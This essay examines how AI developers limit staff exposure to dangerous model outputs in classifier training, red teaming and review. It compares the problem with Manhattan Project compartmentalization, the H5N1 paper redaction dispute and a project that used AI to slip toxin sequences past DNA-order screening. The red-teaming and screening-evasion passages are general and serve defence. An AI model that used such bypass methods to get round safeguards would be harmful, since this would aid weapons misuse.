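# Who should see dangerous AI outputs: limiting exposure among the people who test and filter them

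## Who reads dangerous model outputs, and the risks of showing too much or too little

Companies that run large AI models try to stop people from using them to build weapons. One of their main tools is the misuse classifier, an AI system that scans conversations with a model and flags or blocks those in which someone asks for or receives dangerous help. The most serious cases involve chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Someone has to train the classifier to recognize dangerous help and then test whether it can. Both jobs usually require people to read the dangerous text, or something close to it.

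Exposure is the amount of hazardous content a person sees while doing this work. A reader who sees too much may leak it or be harmed by it, while one who sees too little may get the answer wrong. Nuclear weapons programs, biology journals and social media companies all had to decide how much to show their own people before AI developers did.

### One classifier from start to finish

OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) and Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) outline how the two developers guard against this kind of misuse. Neither gives a full list of who reads which outputs, so some of this has to be inferred from what each task requires.

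The work begins with a description of the threat, which covers who might seek a weapon, by what routes, and where along those routes a model's help would matter. Anthropic consulted Deloitte and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization that tests AI models, and drew on an expert workshop. OpenAI consulted specialists in biosecurity, bioweapons and bioterrorism. These people decide what counts as dangerous, which requires knowing the hazardous material well. Presumably most of them knew it already, so the job adds little to their exposure. But it also produces a list of the routes that worry experts most, which would save an attacker a good deal of searching even if every item were already public. Anthropic published its report with redactions, partly to withhold information that could help attackers.

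Next the developer needs examples of requests the classifier should catch and of innocent ones that resemble them. People or a model can write these examples, which are called synthetic data because they are written for the purpose rather than taken from real users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025), the paper behind Anthropic's system, credits one group with the synthetic data and another with training the classifier. Jerry Wei belonged to both groups, so this looks like an ordinary division of labor rather than a strict separation of staff. At OpenAI, trainers with master's degrees and doctorates in biology helped create and check the evaluation data. A prompt writer needs to know enough about the subject to decide what a dangerous question sounds like, but usually doesn't need to know the answer.

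Then a model answers the prompts, producing new hazardous text. Testers learn little from a model trained to refuse, so in *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment*, SecureBio asks developers for versions without safety filters or safety training. These versions show what someone could get by bypassing the safeguards. Nobody has to read the answers at this step, but they are stored on a server where someone could.

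Annotators, who label examples as harmful or benign, probably read more dangerous model output than anyone else. For each exchange, they decide whether the answer gives the kind of help that the threat description rules out. They therefore need to see the question, the answer and enough of the threat description to apply it. The hard part is deciding how much of the description they need.

Engineers train the classifier on those labels. They can run the training, count the mistakes and adjust the threshold at which the classifier blocks an answer without reading any examples. But when the classifier passes something that an annotator marked as harmful, the quickest way to find out why is to read the exchange. The label may be wrong, or the training data may have had no similar cases.

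Before release, red teamers try to make the model produce harmful output despite its safeguards, and graders (people or models) score the results for accuracy, completeness or danger. According to OpenAI, most expert red teamers lack the background to judge whether a biological answer is harmful, and most biologists have no practice in breaking models, so the company pairs them up for its most sophisticated tests. A red teamer working alone might obtain a dangerous answer without knowing it, or report a useless one as dangerous. Outside graders can also keep material away from the developer. SecureBio reports only overall statistics from its private tests and withholds the solutions so that developers can't tune a model to particular tasks. This also means the developer's staff have no answer key to read.

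After a model is released, the texts to be reviewed come from real users. Anthropic runs classifiers that read inputs and outputs in real time, and more powerful ones that search conversations afterwards for attempts to get round the safeguards. At OpenAI, a response that looks unsafe to the filters triggers a block and an automated review, and a human reviewer steps in when needed. The decision at this point is whether to leave the user's account alone, suspend it, investigate further or, in egregious cases, notify law enforcement. One message is often not enough to decide this. Anthropic expects that a non-expert would need dozens of queries over weeks or months, so a single exchange may not show the pattern a reviewer is looking for.

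Staff can make some decisions without reading hazardous text. Anthropic exempts certain customers from the real-time blocking when their work requires it, and the staff who vet them consider whether the organization is legitimate, whether it follows Anthropic's policies and how well it protects information.

### Clearance, need-to-know and compartments

Governments have established terms for limiting who sees sensitive information. Barack Obama's December 2009 executive order on classified information, reproduced on the White House's *21st Century Government* page, let a person see a secret only if an official had found them eligible, they had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they had a need-to-know. The finding of eligibility is usually called a clearance, and it means the government trusts the person with secrets up to a given level. The order had three levels, Confidential, Secret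 and Top Secret, based on how much damage a leak could do. Need-to-know limits everyone, including people with a Top Secret clearance, to the information their task requires.

Compartmentalization means dividing information among people so that each sees only a part. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, describes groupings of information that cut across classification levels and control access more finely than levels alone. For example, two people with the same clearance may be unable to read each other's files if they work on different projects.

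The order defined access as the "ability or opportunity" to gain knowledge of classified information. By that standard, everyone who can open the folder of model answers has access to it, even if they never do. The order also limited needless secrecy. It required agencies to make classified information as accessible as possible to people who met the conditions, and officials in significant doubt about the right classification level had to choose the lower one.

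AI developers have borrowed parts of this. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026), the company's safety rulebook, requires Anthropic to share its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees. Previously, the reports had to go to all staff with "regular clearance", which appears from the wording to be an internal status rather than a government clearance. The policy also lets several outside reviewers each read different unredacted sections, which is effectively compartmentalization.

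### Information hazards and aggregation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". He set aside the harm that falsehoods can do. Some of the hazards he described come from specific data, such as a blueprint, and others from a general idea, which may be all a capable person needs. He also described an attention hazard, where drawing attention to a potent fact raises the risk even though the fact is already known. The experts' threat description poses this hazard, because a better ranking of the dangers would be more useful to someone who wanted to cause harm.

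Bostrom's definition is very wide, since almost any fact could help somebody do harm, and a classifier that enforced it would have to block much of a biology course. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), a working paper from the Meselson Center at the research organization RAND, identifies a smaller class of information hazards "of concern", which someone could misapply with little or no modification and with broad consequences. The center scores probability and impact on five-point scales to help researchers decide what to publish. Annotators' instructions need a similar cut-off, or two careful people will label the same paragraph differently.

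Texts that are harmless separately can also become hazardous in combination, which is called aggregation. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, a burglar benefits from knowing both where a family keeps its money and when it will be home. Either fact alone is much less useful. The White House order let officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they revealed a connection that the separate items did not, provided the connection itself met the usual standard for secrecy.

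One way to limit exposure is to split each document among several annotators. If ten annotators each read a tenth, none of them can assemble the whole, but each may correctly label their own part harmless, and a dangerous document then passes. The protection also weakens over time, because an annotator who sees one fragment a day will have seen a couple of hundred by the end of the year.

### Leaks and wrong labels

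A reader can pass on dangerous material, through malice or carelessness, or use it themselves. The more readers there are, the greater the chance that one of them will. Vetting lowers the chance for each reader, and giving each reader access to only part of the material limits what any one of them could give away. Readers may also be in danger themselves. Bostrom lists a "knowing-too-much hazard", where having information makes its holder a target, and an annotator who could recite a weapons answer key would be worth bribing or threatening.

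Withholding information also causes problems, and people in biosecurity complain about it. In 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers*, a collection of interviews by a careers-advice organization, one expert described the staff who handle orders for custom DNA and must judge whether a sequence could serve as a weapon. They can ask the government for help, but it tells them only some of the sequences it considers dangerous. The expert thought this treated the staff responsible for screening as untrusted outsiders. Another interviewee suspected severe mistakes in colleagues' threat models but couldn't check, because the colleagues kept the details to themselves.

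These are the opinions of unnamed people, and others in the same collection wanted more caution. A complete list of dangerous sequences would also help an attacker, which is presumably why the government withholds some of them. But a screener can hardly be expected to recognize a danger that nobody has described.

Suppose a bakery wants a classifier to catch staff messages that give away the recipe for its famous loaf. It won't tell its annotators the recipe, so it asks them to flag anything that looks like a trade secret. One message mentions leaving the dough in the cellar overnight, next to the apples. The annotator takes this for chat about storage and marks it harmless, but it is a missed danger, because the message reveals the one step no rival has worked out. Another message gives flour, water and salt to the gram, with oven temperatures. The annotator flags it, which is a false alarm,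 because the same recipe is printed on the back of every bag of flour.

The false alarm is cheap to prevent. The bakery can hand its annotators a stack of published recipes, which reveals nothing. To prevent the missed danger, it has to tell them something about the cellar and the apples, or else send doubtful messages to a baker who already knows. (It could also flag everything that isn't in a published recipe, but then it would be flagging most of what the staff write to each other.)

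Real safeguards can err by answering dangerous requests or by blocking benign ones. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* presents a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, that checks whether models refuse dangerous biological requests and still answer benign ones. Most use of AI in biology is legitimate, so even a low rate of false alarms can block many legitimate requests. If one request in 10,000 were dangerous and a classifier wrongly blocked 1% of the rest, it would block about 100 requests from scientists and students for every dangerous request it received.

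More exposure doesn't always correct a wrong label. The baker's apprentice can label the message once he hears about the apples, but a red teamer who doesn't know biology can read the whole transcript and still not know whether the answer would work.

### Text that instructs and images that hurt

Reading can also harm the reader. The clearest evidence comes from content moderators, who review violent and sexual material for online platforms. Bostrom's typology covers this harm under "psychological reaction hazard", where information makes the person who receives it sad or distressed, and the slower "mindset hazard", where information changes a person's whole outlook for the worse.

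Much of what moderators see is graphic and harms the person looking at it. Most CBRN text, by contrast, reads like a laboratory manual, and many people would find it dull. Dread of the subject may still wear on someone who reads it all day, but the main worry is that the instructions will spread and someone will later use them to harm other people.

Graphic material and instructive text therefore call for different protections, and some measures that reduce the risk from one increase the risk from the other. A manager can spread graphic material over more people and rotate them so that nobody sees too much of it, but doing the same with instructive text increases the number of people who could leak it. Restricting the work to a trusted few makes sense for an answer about weapons, but with graphic images it leaves those few to bear all the distress.

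The way material is presented can also have opposite effects. Bostrom observed that a vivid account can set off mental processes that dry prose does not, so a plain summary or a blurred picture may spare a moderator much of the distress. A plain summary of a dangerous procedure, though, may be a better set of instructions than the original. Removing specifics makes technical text safer, but graders often need those specifics to judge whether the answer is right.

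Automated tools can do some of the reviewing. For child sexual abuse material, OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes a dedicated classifier from Thorn and blocklists from partners such as the Internet Watch Foundation. With a list of known material, people don't have to judge the same item twice. Such a list would help less with dangerous instructions, because anyone can reword them without losing the content.

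A flagged conversation can contain both kinds at once. Someone who asks for technical help may also describe at length what they want to do with it, and a reviewer deciding whether to call the police can't skip that description. If the company limits technical exposure to a handful of trusted reviewers, those same few people will read all of these descriptions too.

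## The Manhattan Project: need-to-know and its costs

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs for the United States during the Second World War, applied need-to-know on a very large scale. It employed more than 160,000 people at its peak, and most of them didn't know what they were making. Its managers had to decide how much of the secret each group of workers needed to know to do its job, as an AI developer has to decide for its annotators.

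### Groves's rule

General Leslie Groves, an Army engineer, took over the project in the autumn of 1942. *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official history by the National Counterintelligence Center, quotes him as wanting each man to know "everything he needed to know to do his job and nothing else". Groves believed this would improve output as well as security, because people who couldn't look into a colleague's problem would get on with their own.

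Civilian research managers had already adopted compartmentalization in 1940, mainly for laboratories, and the Army extended it to nearly everything else. Employees worked in small teams that were not allowed to inspect or discuss other teams' work. The Army divided the blueprints of the production plants so that no one person's share revealed much about the whole. It told manufacturers not to make and assemble a piece of equipment in the same place, and plant managers to spread their orders for raw materials over several suppliers. At one plant, officials gave the workers a plausible but false account of the process and the product, and warned them that they were hearing it only so they could do their jobs.

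Workers wore badges whose color showed how much they were allowed to know, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014), and nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission. Written agreements governed what one laboratory could tell another. In June 1943 Groves met J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, and Arthur Compton, who ran a related laboratory in Chicago. They agreed that the two laboratories would exchange only information that helped the work at both. The agreement listed what they could and couldn't share and named the people who could share it. To discuss the most sensitive matters, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to go to Chicago in person. Within weeks, Oppenheimer was worried that the links between Los Alamos and the other sites were inadequate.

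Oppenheimer won an exception to the need-to-know rule inside Los Alamos. Groves wanted the scientists to work only on the bomb, while Oppenheimer, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history on the Atomic Archive website, wanted them to remain as much of an academic community as possible. He thought they needed to hear about each other's problems to solve the hard ones, and the laboratory began to hold a weekly colloquium. Groves complained that the talks covered too much of the project. Oppenheimer replied that they were good for morale, and the two men agreed to admit the scientific staff but not the technicians. Groves still barred discussion of production schedules and of engineering details from other sites.

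Some scientists still found this intolerable. The physicist Edward Condon decided after only a month at Los Alamos that he would be more useful elsewhere. He wrote that the policy meant attempting an extremely difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back".

### Rules without reasons at Oak Ridge

In *Los Alamos From Below*, a talk he gave about thirty years later, the physicist Richard Feynman described the effect of the need-to-know rule at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where a plant was going to separate the kind of uranium a bomb needs from the more common kind. The senior staff knew they were separating uranium, but not how the bomb worked or how powerful it would be. The people under them had no idea what they were working on.

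The first sign of trouble was that the staff kept getting their assays wrong, even with instructions from Los Alamos. An assay measures how much of the wanted uranium the product contains. Emilio Segrè, a Los Alamos physicist, said the only remedy was for him to go and watch them do it. The Army refused at first because its policy was to keep Los Alamos's information in one place, but Segrè insisted and eventually went.

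As he walked through the plant, he saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium solution and asked whether they would handle the purified material the same way. They said they would. He asked whether it would explode, a possibility nobody there had considered. According to Feynman, the Army took the alarm that followed as proof that it should never have let any information through.

The Army had considered the danger. It knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb would take, and it reasoned that the plant would never hold that much. It didn't know that far less uranium can start a chain reaction when it is dissolved in water. The radiation from such a reaction can kill people nearby even without a bomb-sized explosion. So the workers with the container didn't know it could be dangerous, the officers guarding the secret knew only part of the physics, and the physicists who knew the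 rest had never seen the container.

Oppenheimer telegraphed Segrè to go through the entire plant and note where material would collect. Meanwhile, two groups at Los Alamos worked out how much could safely come together, one for solutions and the other, Feynman's, for dry powder. The head of the first group was supposed to deliver the results, but he caught pneumonia, so Feynman went instead. Feynman found things worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed the boxes piled up in one room but had missed the ones just behind the wall in the next room.

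Before the meeting where Feynman was to explain all this, a colonel sent word that he should tell the staff how to stay safe but not how neutrons work. Feynman answered that people couldn't obey a bunch of rules unless they understood the reasons. He added that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety without a full explanation, a line Oppenheimer had given him in case the right people stayed away from the meeting. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed to let him explain.

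Feynman told the meeting things that were elementary at Los Alamos but entirely new at Oak Ridge. The staff set up groups to make their own calculations, and the engineers began redesigning. When he came back a few months later, they showed him blueprints for a new plant meant to stay safe if any one valve stuck. Feynman couldn't read the symbols, so to find out whether a small square was a valve or a window, he pointed at one and asked what would happen if that valve got stuck. The engineers traced the pipes on the drawings and told him he had found a fault.

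The boxes show how the colonel's plan could have gone wrong. Two crews on either side of a wall could both obey a simple limit on the number of boxes in a room and still put too much uranium together. Someone who knows why the boxes must stay apart can see that the wall may make no difference. Feynman asked about the valve by pure luck, but it took engineers who understood the danger to see that the answer was bad.

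None of this actually broke Groves's rule. If the staff couldn't run the plant safely without knowing about neutrons, then they needed to know about neutrons to do their job. The mistake was in judging what they needed, and the officers who made that judgment didn't know enough physics to make it well. (Feynman never says whether the assays came right in the end.)

### The computing group

Feynman's other story is about technicians at Los Alamos, whom the exception for scientists didn't cover. One group used IBM punched-card machines to calculate how much energy a bomb would release. The operators were soldiers the Army had picked from all over the country for the engineering ability they had shown in high school. The Army put them in barracks and told them nothing. They punched numbers they didn't understand and finished three problems in nine months.

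When Feynman took over the group, Oppenheimer got special permission from the security staff for him to tell the operators in a lecture what they were doing. Feynman called the result a "complete transformation". The operators worked through the night without supervision, improved the method and invented several of the programs the group used. They then did nine problems in three months, nine times their previous rate.

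Besides hearing the lecture, the group got a new head. The previous one, Stanley Frankel, had designed the system but then became so fascinated by the machines that he stopped supervising anybody and was busy making one of them print a mathematical table the laboratory already had. The group also began to run two or three problems through the machines at once, on cards of different colors, which raises output even if each problem takes as long as before. Feynman's figure of nine problems in three months works out to three a month, but later in the same talk a colleague puts the output at nearly two a month, and Feynman doesn't correct him. On that figure the improvement was nearly sixfold, and some unknown part of it came from the new head and from running problems together.

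Better evidence comes from a rush job shortly before the first bomb test. Feynman's wife had just died, and he was away for part of it. When the operators found an error in a calculation, they would normally have had to go back and redo it. But they had noticed that a mistake on one card affects only the neighboring cards at first and spreads a little further with each cycle. So they made a small deck of the cards around the error and ran it separately. The small deck cycled faster, so it caught up with the main deck and replaced the spoiled part. When Feynman came back and began to object to the cards of several colors in circulation, the operators told him to get out.

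It's hard to imagine anyone doing this without understanding what the numbers in the calculation meant, but someone could understand that without knowing that the calculation was for a bomb. Feynman's lecture covered both the purpose of the work and the meaning of the numbers, so we can't tell from his story how much each contributed. The distinction matters for people who label weapons text, because a developer can tell them what the classifier is for without revealing anything hazardous, but can't so freely tell them what makes an answer dangerous.

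Another example in the talk supports Groves's approach. Before the machines arrived, the laboratory tested Frankel's method with a room of women using hand calculators. Each woman did only one operation, such as multiplying, adding or cubing, and then passed the card along. They worked far faster than when each person did every step, and as fast as the machines were expected to go. Apparently, people can do very well with a narrow piece of a procedure when someone else has already worked it out.

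Both stories are the recollections of one man, who told them for laughs and looks good in them. Feynman also had a long-running quarrel with the security staff. He picked the locks on filing cabinets to show how poor they were, and on a bet he got the mail censors to pass a description of a hole in the fence. His claim that the Oak Ridge plant would have blown up if nobody had paid attention is a guess. But he describes the setting accurately. The National Counterintelligence Center also describes plants where most workers didn't know exactly what they were making, and a mistake like the one Segrè spotted is not surprising in such plants.

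### The case for secrecy

Leo Szilard, a physicist who had pressed the government to start the work, thought the harm was much greater. He told Congress after the war that the United States could have had the bomb eighteen months earlier without compartmentalization, because scientists who held related facts had been unable to combine them. On another occasion he said that compartmentalization hadn't been very successful, since significant matters gradually leaked through. These claims are in tension, because the rules would have caused less delay if scientists were learning the information despite them.

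The historian Stanley Goldberg thought that Groves deserved more credit than the scientists had given him. *Who Was the Man Behind the Manhattan Project?* (Isenstein, 1995) reports that Goldberg at first shared the usual view of Groves as a bumbling officer who cared only about procedure, but came to call him "a genius at putting large organizations together". Groves divided a huge task into manageable pieces and reassembled them, and the bomb was ready in under three years. According to *Big Science* (Goldberg, 1995), Groves found little discipline in the project when he arrived and judged its security inadequate. Within three months he had committed more than half a billion dollars and decided to build full-scale factories without the usual pilot plants. *Groves and the Scientists* (Goldberg, 1995) describes the scientists' work as crucial but only one of a host of critical components.

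This is a better defense of dividing up the work than of keeping each team's work secret from the others. A manager can give each team a small task and still let it ask what the next team is doing. The logic of Groves's system was that if one person sees the whole and can fit the parts together, everyone else can manage with less information. But the system fails when whoever is at the top is also missing information, as the Army was at Oak Ridge.

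There is firmer evidence that secrecy helped against Germany. Quist, in *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, a guide for officials who classify nuclear information, recounts how German scientists mismeasured a property of carbon and gave up on it as a reactor material. American scientists had the right figure and kept it out of the journals. Quist thinks German research would probably have gone much better if the Americans had published it. But they still circulated such results to other American researchers in the field, so the case supports keeping information from outsiders more than it supports restricting it among insiders. Quist also points out that the project had recruited most of the world's leading experts, so information could still flow among the people best able to use it. An organization with fewer experts might suffer more from the same rules.

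A month after the war ended, the physicist James Franck conceded that the Army officers had had to be unrelenting, but said that the need-to-know policy had wasted talent and lost precious time. Both may be true, but nobody can rerun the project with looser restrictions to measure how much time was lost.

Groves also applied his need-to-know rule to Congress, most of whose members voted for the money without knowing what it was for. Officials briefed a few congressional leaders only in 1944, when the project needed at least $600 million for the next year. According to Goldberg, Groves and some of the project's civilian leaders feared that a furious Congress would investigate them if the war ended before the bomb was used. Goldberg believed this fear almost certainly played some part in the decision to drop it.

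### Klaus Fuchs

Groves relied on clearance as well as compartments, but he would relax the clearance rules for someone he badly wanted. In June 1943 an Army investigator reported that Oppenheimer might still be connected with the Communist Party, and listed replacing him as one option. Groves ordered that Oppenheimer be cleared without delay, regardless of what was in the file, because he was "absolutely essential to the project".

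The investigators worried about Oppenheimer, but it was Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, who gave away the bomb. Fuchs was passing what he knew about it to the Soviet Union by June 1945 at the latest, and he continued until the British arrested him in early 1950. Feynman, a friend from the dormitory, borrowed Fuchs's car to get to Albuquerque when his wife died, and learned later that Fuchs had been using it to take secrets to Santa Fe. The project's counterintelligence agents didn't discover any of the Soviet spying at Los Alamos until after the war, when the Soviet government probably already knew more about the bomb than most of Congress did.

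Clearance failed completely with Fuchs. Officials judge a person by what they can find out and choose to take seriously, and once they had let Fuchs in, he looked like any other hard-working physicist, even to his friends.

The Fuchs case only partly supports Groves over Oppenheimer on the colloquium. Fuchs belonged to the scientific staff, who could hear about problems well beyond their own, and tighter compartments would have kept some of that from him. But he presumably needed much of what he knew for his own work on the bomb, and a strict need-to-know rule would have let him have it.

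Compartments probably offer more protection against people with peripheral roles. David Greenglass, an Army sergeant at Los Alamos, also helped Soviet agents obtain secrets, but he took no part in the scientists' discussions and presumably had less to give. Compartments also help against carelessness, which together with ignorance caused most of the leaks that the project's investigators traced. A machine operator who doesn't know what the plant makes can't reveal it by accident. Compartments protect least against the experts at the center, who need to see nearly everything and are the hardest to replace. A grader who has to judge whether an entire weapons plan would work is in much the same position.

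### Requiring both

Obama's 2009 order on classified information, Executive Order 13526, required people to have both a clearance and a need to know. Under such a rule, neither a spy who fools the people granting clearances nor a loyal colleague who is just curious can read everything.

Nuclear weapons secrets also come under a separate law, the Atomic Energy Act. Groves thought its test for clearance was stricter than the one he had used. At the 1954 hearing on Oppenheimer's clearance, he said he would not clear Oppenheimer under the act because, as he read it, a person's usefulness could not count in their favor.

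Even when both conditions are required, somebody still has to decide what each person needs to know for each task, and they may understand the task as poorly as the Army understood uranium in water. The same problem comes up with a nuclear classifier whose builders had no access to the secrets it was supposed to protect.

One harm of classification, according to Quist, is that people make wrong decisions when need-to-know or clearance rules keep relevant facts from them. In his example, the British navy chose a system for aiming its warships' guns in 1912 and 1913. It kept the competing systems and the selection process secret, which Quist calls a major reason it picked the inferior system. The navy suffered severely for this choice at the Battle of Jutland in 1916.

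Mistakes also last longer in secret work because fewer people can catch them. Any specialist can challenge a published result, but a classified report has few readers, and possibly none with the expertise to judge it. Quist suspects that such errors are among the most expensive consequences of classifying science. Need-to-know restricts scrutiny further, since a scientist may be unable to discuss a problem with a colleague who has the same clearance but works on something else.

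Groves admitted to a Senate committee in 1946 that scientists do better work the more they know about their own and related fields, but he said that military security outweighed this in atomic research. He could see what he was giving up, but people who lack a fact often don't know there is anything to ask for. The staff at Oak Ridge knew that their assays were wrong, but they had no reason to ask about the container until Segrè arrived.

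## Restricting hazardous biology: the 2011–12 bird flu papers and the 2025 Paraphrase Project

US law treats nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment it is created, but nearly all biology is unclassified, and biologists expect to publish their findings. The government mainly controls access to dangerous organisms. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, run by the health and agriculture departments, a laboratory must register before it can keep any of the listed pathogens and toxins. Each person who will have access needs an FBI security risk assessment, which checks for legal disqualifications such as a serious criminal conviction or involvement with terrorists. For the most dangerous agents and toxins, the laboratory must also judge whether the person is suitable before granting access, and keep monitoring them for warning signs afterward.

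Laboratories may give access only to people with a legitimate need for it, so the program combines something like a clearance with something like need-to-know. But both apply far more to materials than to information, so someone who fails the FBI check can still read every published paper about the materials they aren't allowed to handle. In late 2011, two unpublished papers on bird flu led the government to try restricting information as well.

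### A plan to redact the bird flu papers

The papers concerned H5N1, a flu virus that was devastating bird populations. It had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, but it did not spread from person to person. Two teams with US government funding altered the virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use to model transmission between humans. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin-Madison.

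*A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* recounts that Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. So by the time anyone discussed secrecy, the general idea was already public and only the details were left to protect.

Fouchier had sent his paper to the journal *Science*, and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee of experts, to review both. The board could make recommendations but had no legal power to stop or change a publication. It first limited exposure among its own members. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* describes packages that began arriving by courier on October 12, with instructions to protect the manuscripts inside and destroy them after review. Eight members received the manuscripts first, and the rest of the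 22 voting members joined the review soon afterwards.

In December the board voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full. It wanted the journals to leave out the details another laboratory would need to repeat the experiments. The members thought the likely benefits, such as better vaccines or monitoring wild birds for dangerous mutations, did not justify the risk that someone would use the results to make a weapon. They also worried about accidents in laboratories that tried to repeat the work, but *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* describes this as a secondary concern, at least at first.

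According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, the board's chair explained that people with a legitimate need to know should still get the details, and that the United States was not trying to dominate a global issue. Authorized researchers would receive the complete results separately, while everyone else would read the redacted versions.

Fouchier wanted to publish everything. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* reports that he argued scientists who monitor flu in the affected countries needed the details, so that if they found the same mutations in the field, their governments could act aggressively to stamp out the outbreak. He also thought terrorists would never attempt anything so difficult when they had much easier options.

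The evidence for his point about terrorists is mixed. RAND's *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* reports that al-Qaeda's deputy leader started a biological weapons program in 2001 after studying Western biomedical books and journals. Using only open literature, the group set up a rudimentary laboratory and began growing a pathogen, but it never managed a biological attack.

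The World Health Organization (WHO) had a different objection. In a statement of December 30, 2011, included in the National Academies' *Official Statements*, it warned that the research could undermine its new framework for pandemic flu, under which countries share their flu viruses and expect a share of the benefits, such as vaccines. A country that had shared its viruses would have had good reason to object if it then had to apply to the US government for the results.

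### Nobody to deliver the details

The board's plan required a system for sharing the details with qualified researchers, but none existed. An organization would have had to decide who qualified, in many countries with different laws, and verify their identities. It would also have had to send them the details and take the blame for any leak. *One Study, Two Paths* cites Ken Berns, a virologist on the board, as saying that there was no good international mechanism for this and that "no agency was willing to take it on".

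In January 2012, flu researchers began a 60-day pause in the work. In February, at the end of a WHO meeting in Geneva, 22 scientists and public health officials from 11 countries issued a letter calling for full publication. A few days later, the US government asked the NSABB to consider revised manuscripts with more information about how easily the altered viruses spread.

The board met on March 29 and 30 and reversed its position. According to CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*, the members unanimously endorsed full publication of Kawaoka's paper and voted 12 to 6 to let Fouchier publish his data, methods and conclusions with some revisions. The health secretary agreed with the board in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on May 2, 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

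People who took part explained the reversal differently. In Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, Kawaoka said the members had come to better understand the public health value of his work. The board's consensus was that the research was less dangerous than it had first seemed. Berns thought the deciding factor was that redaction couldn't be made to work. The reassessment of the research and the problem with redaction probably both mattered. The lack of a system for sharing redacted details affected the two papers equally, so it can't explain why the members agreed about one and split over the other.

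The redaction plan fell through before anyone tried it, so the dispute doesn't show whether flu scientists could have done their work with redacted papers, or whether the authorized researchers would have kept the details secret.

A year later, the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (2013) set out options for Congress to handle future papers of this kind. One was to require a federal license for researchers who carry out these experiments and see the results. This would have extended something like the select agent checks from materials to information. The report cautioned that its options might reduce the number and quality of studies.

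The NSABB's founders intended it to give technical help on difficult cases whenever researchers asked. According to work by Snyder and colleagues that the RAND paper cites, officials have rarely consulted the board, and it has not given such help since the H5N1 controversy. When a group of scientists had to decide in 2023 what to do with another hazardous result, they worked out most of the process themselves.

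### Telling the people who could fix it

That result came from Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Bruce Wittmann, an applied scientist at the company, who were preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. Companies that make DNA to order usually screen each order by comparing it with known dangerous sequences. Horvitz and Wittmann wanted to find out whether freely available AI tools could rewrite a toxin's sequence so that the screening would miss it, while preserving the toxin's shape and perhaps its function. They generated thousands of versions of one well-known toxin, all on a computer. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* recounts that they then asked two large suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, to run these versions through their screening systems, which failed to detect them.

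Greg McKelvey, a White House biosecurity official, brought their paper to the workshop. In The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), Horvitz recalls him advising, "You probably don't want to distribute this". But the people who maintained the screening software needed to know about the flaw, because nobody else could fix it.

Jacob Beal, whose team at RTX BBN Technologies makes one of the screening programs, asked whom they could safely tell. The group reasoned that anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to the problem to be worth including. Beal compared keeping secrets from such people to putting up a door behind someone already in the room.

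General Groves had asked what each person's job required. Beal's group also asked how much the information would add to what the person could already do, a useful question when choosing graders. An experienced toxicologist may learn almost nothing from a dangerous answer that would teach a general annotator a great deal. The toxicologist could still leak the answer, but could probably have written it without the AI's help.

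The team followed a practice from cybersecurity, where researchers commonly keep a newly discovered flaw confidential until somebody has distributed a patch. They worked confidentially for ten months with DNA companies, biosecurity organizations and policymakers. To make sure a fix for one toxin would work for others, they extended the test to 72 proteins and more than 70,000 rewritten versions. Around July 2024, they presented the flaw and the patches to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group of more than 40 companies and organizations in ten countries.

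The patches helped a great deal, but four widely used screening tools still missed an average of 3% of the potentially dangerous sequences, according to Live Science's *AI can now be used to design brand-new viruses*.

### Two years to publish a two-week fix

On a Microsoft podcast, Wittmann said that the major screening platforms had their first patches within a week or two and that the team wrote its paper within a month. The team then spent a year and a half to nearly two years deciding what the paper could include.

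Some of the experts they consulted thought that nobody should ever share this sort of information, because the consequences of misuse could be so large, while others thought that nobody could build defenses without it. At a workshop summarized in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), James Diggans, who runs biosecurity at Twist and worked on the project, described how the team kept removing information from an early report until every reviewer was satisfied. This gave the most cautious reviewers an outsized influence. Nobody could settle a disagreement by experiment, because that would have meant making the proteins to see if they worked as weapons.

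The question reviewers are asked may matter as much as their temperament. Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale, a company that makes AI models of proteins, told the same workshop that his company had asked its outside experts to focus on concrete, immediate risks and set aside imagined ones, and that the experts reached agreement fairly easily. This is one company's account of its own product review, and reviewers can agree on a narrower question because it leaves out the difficult part.

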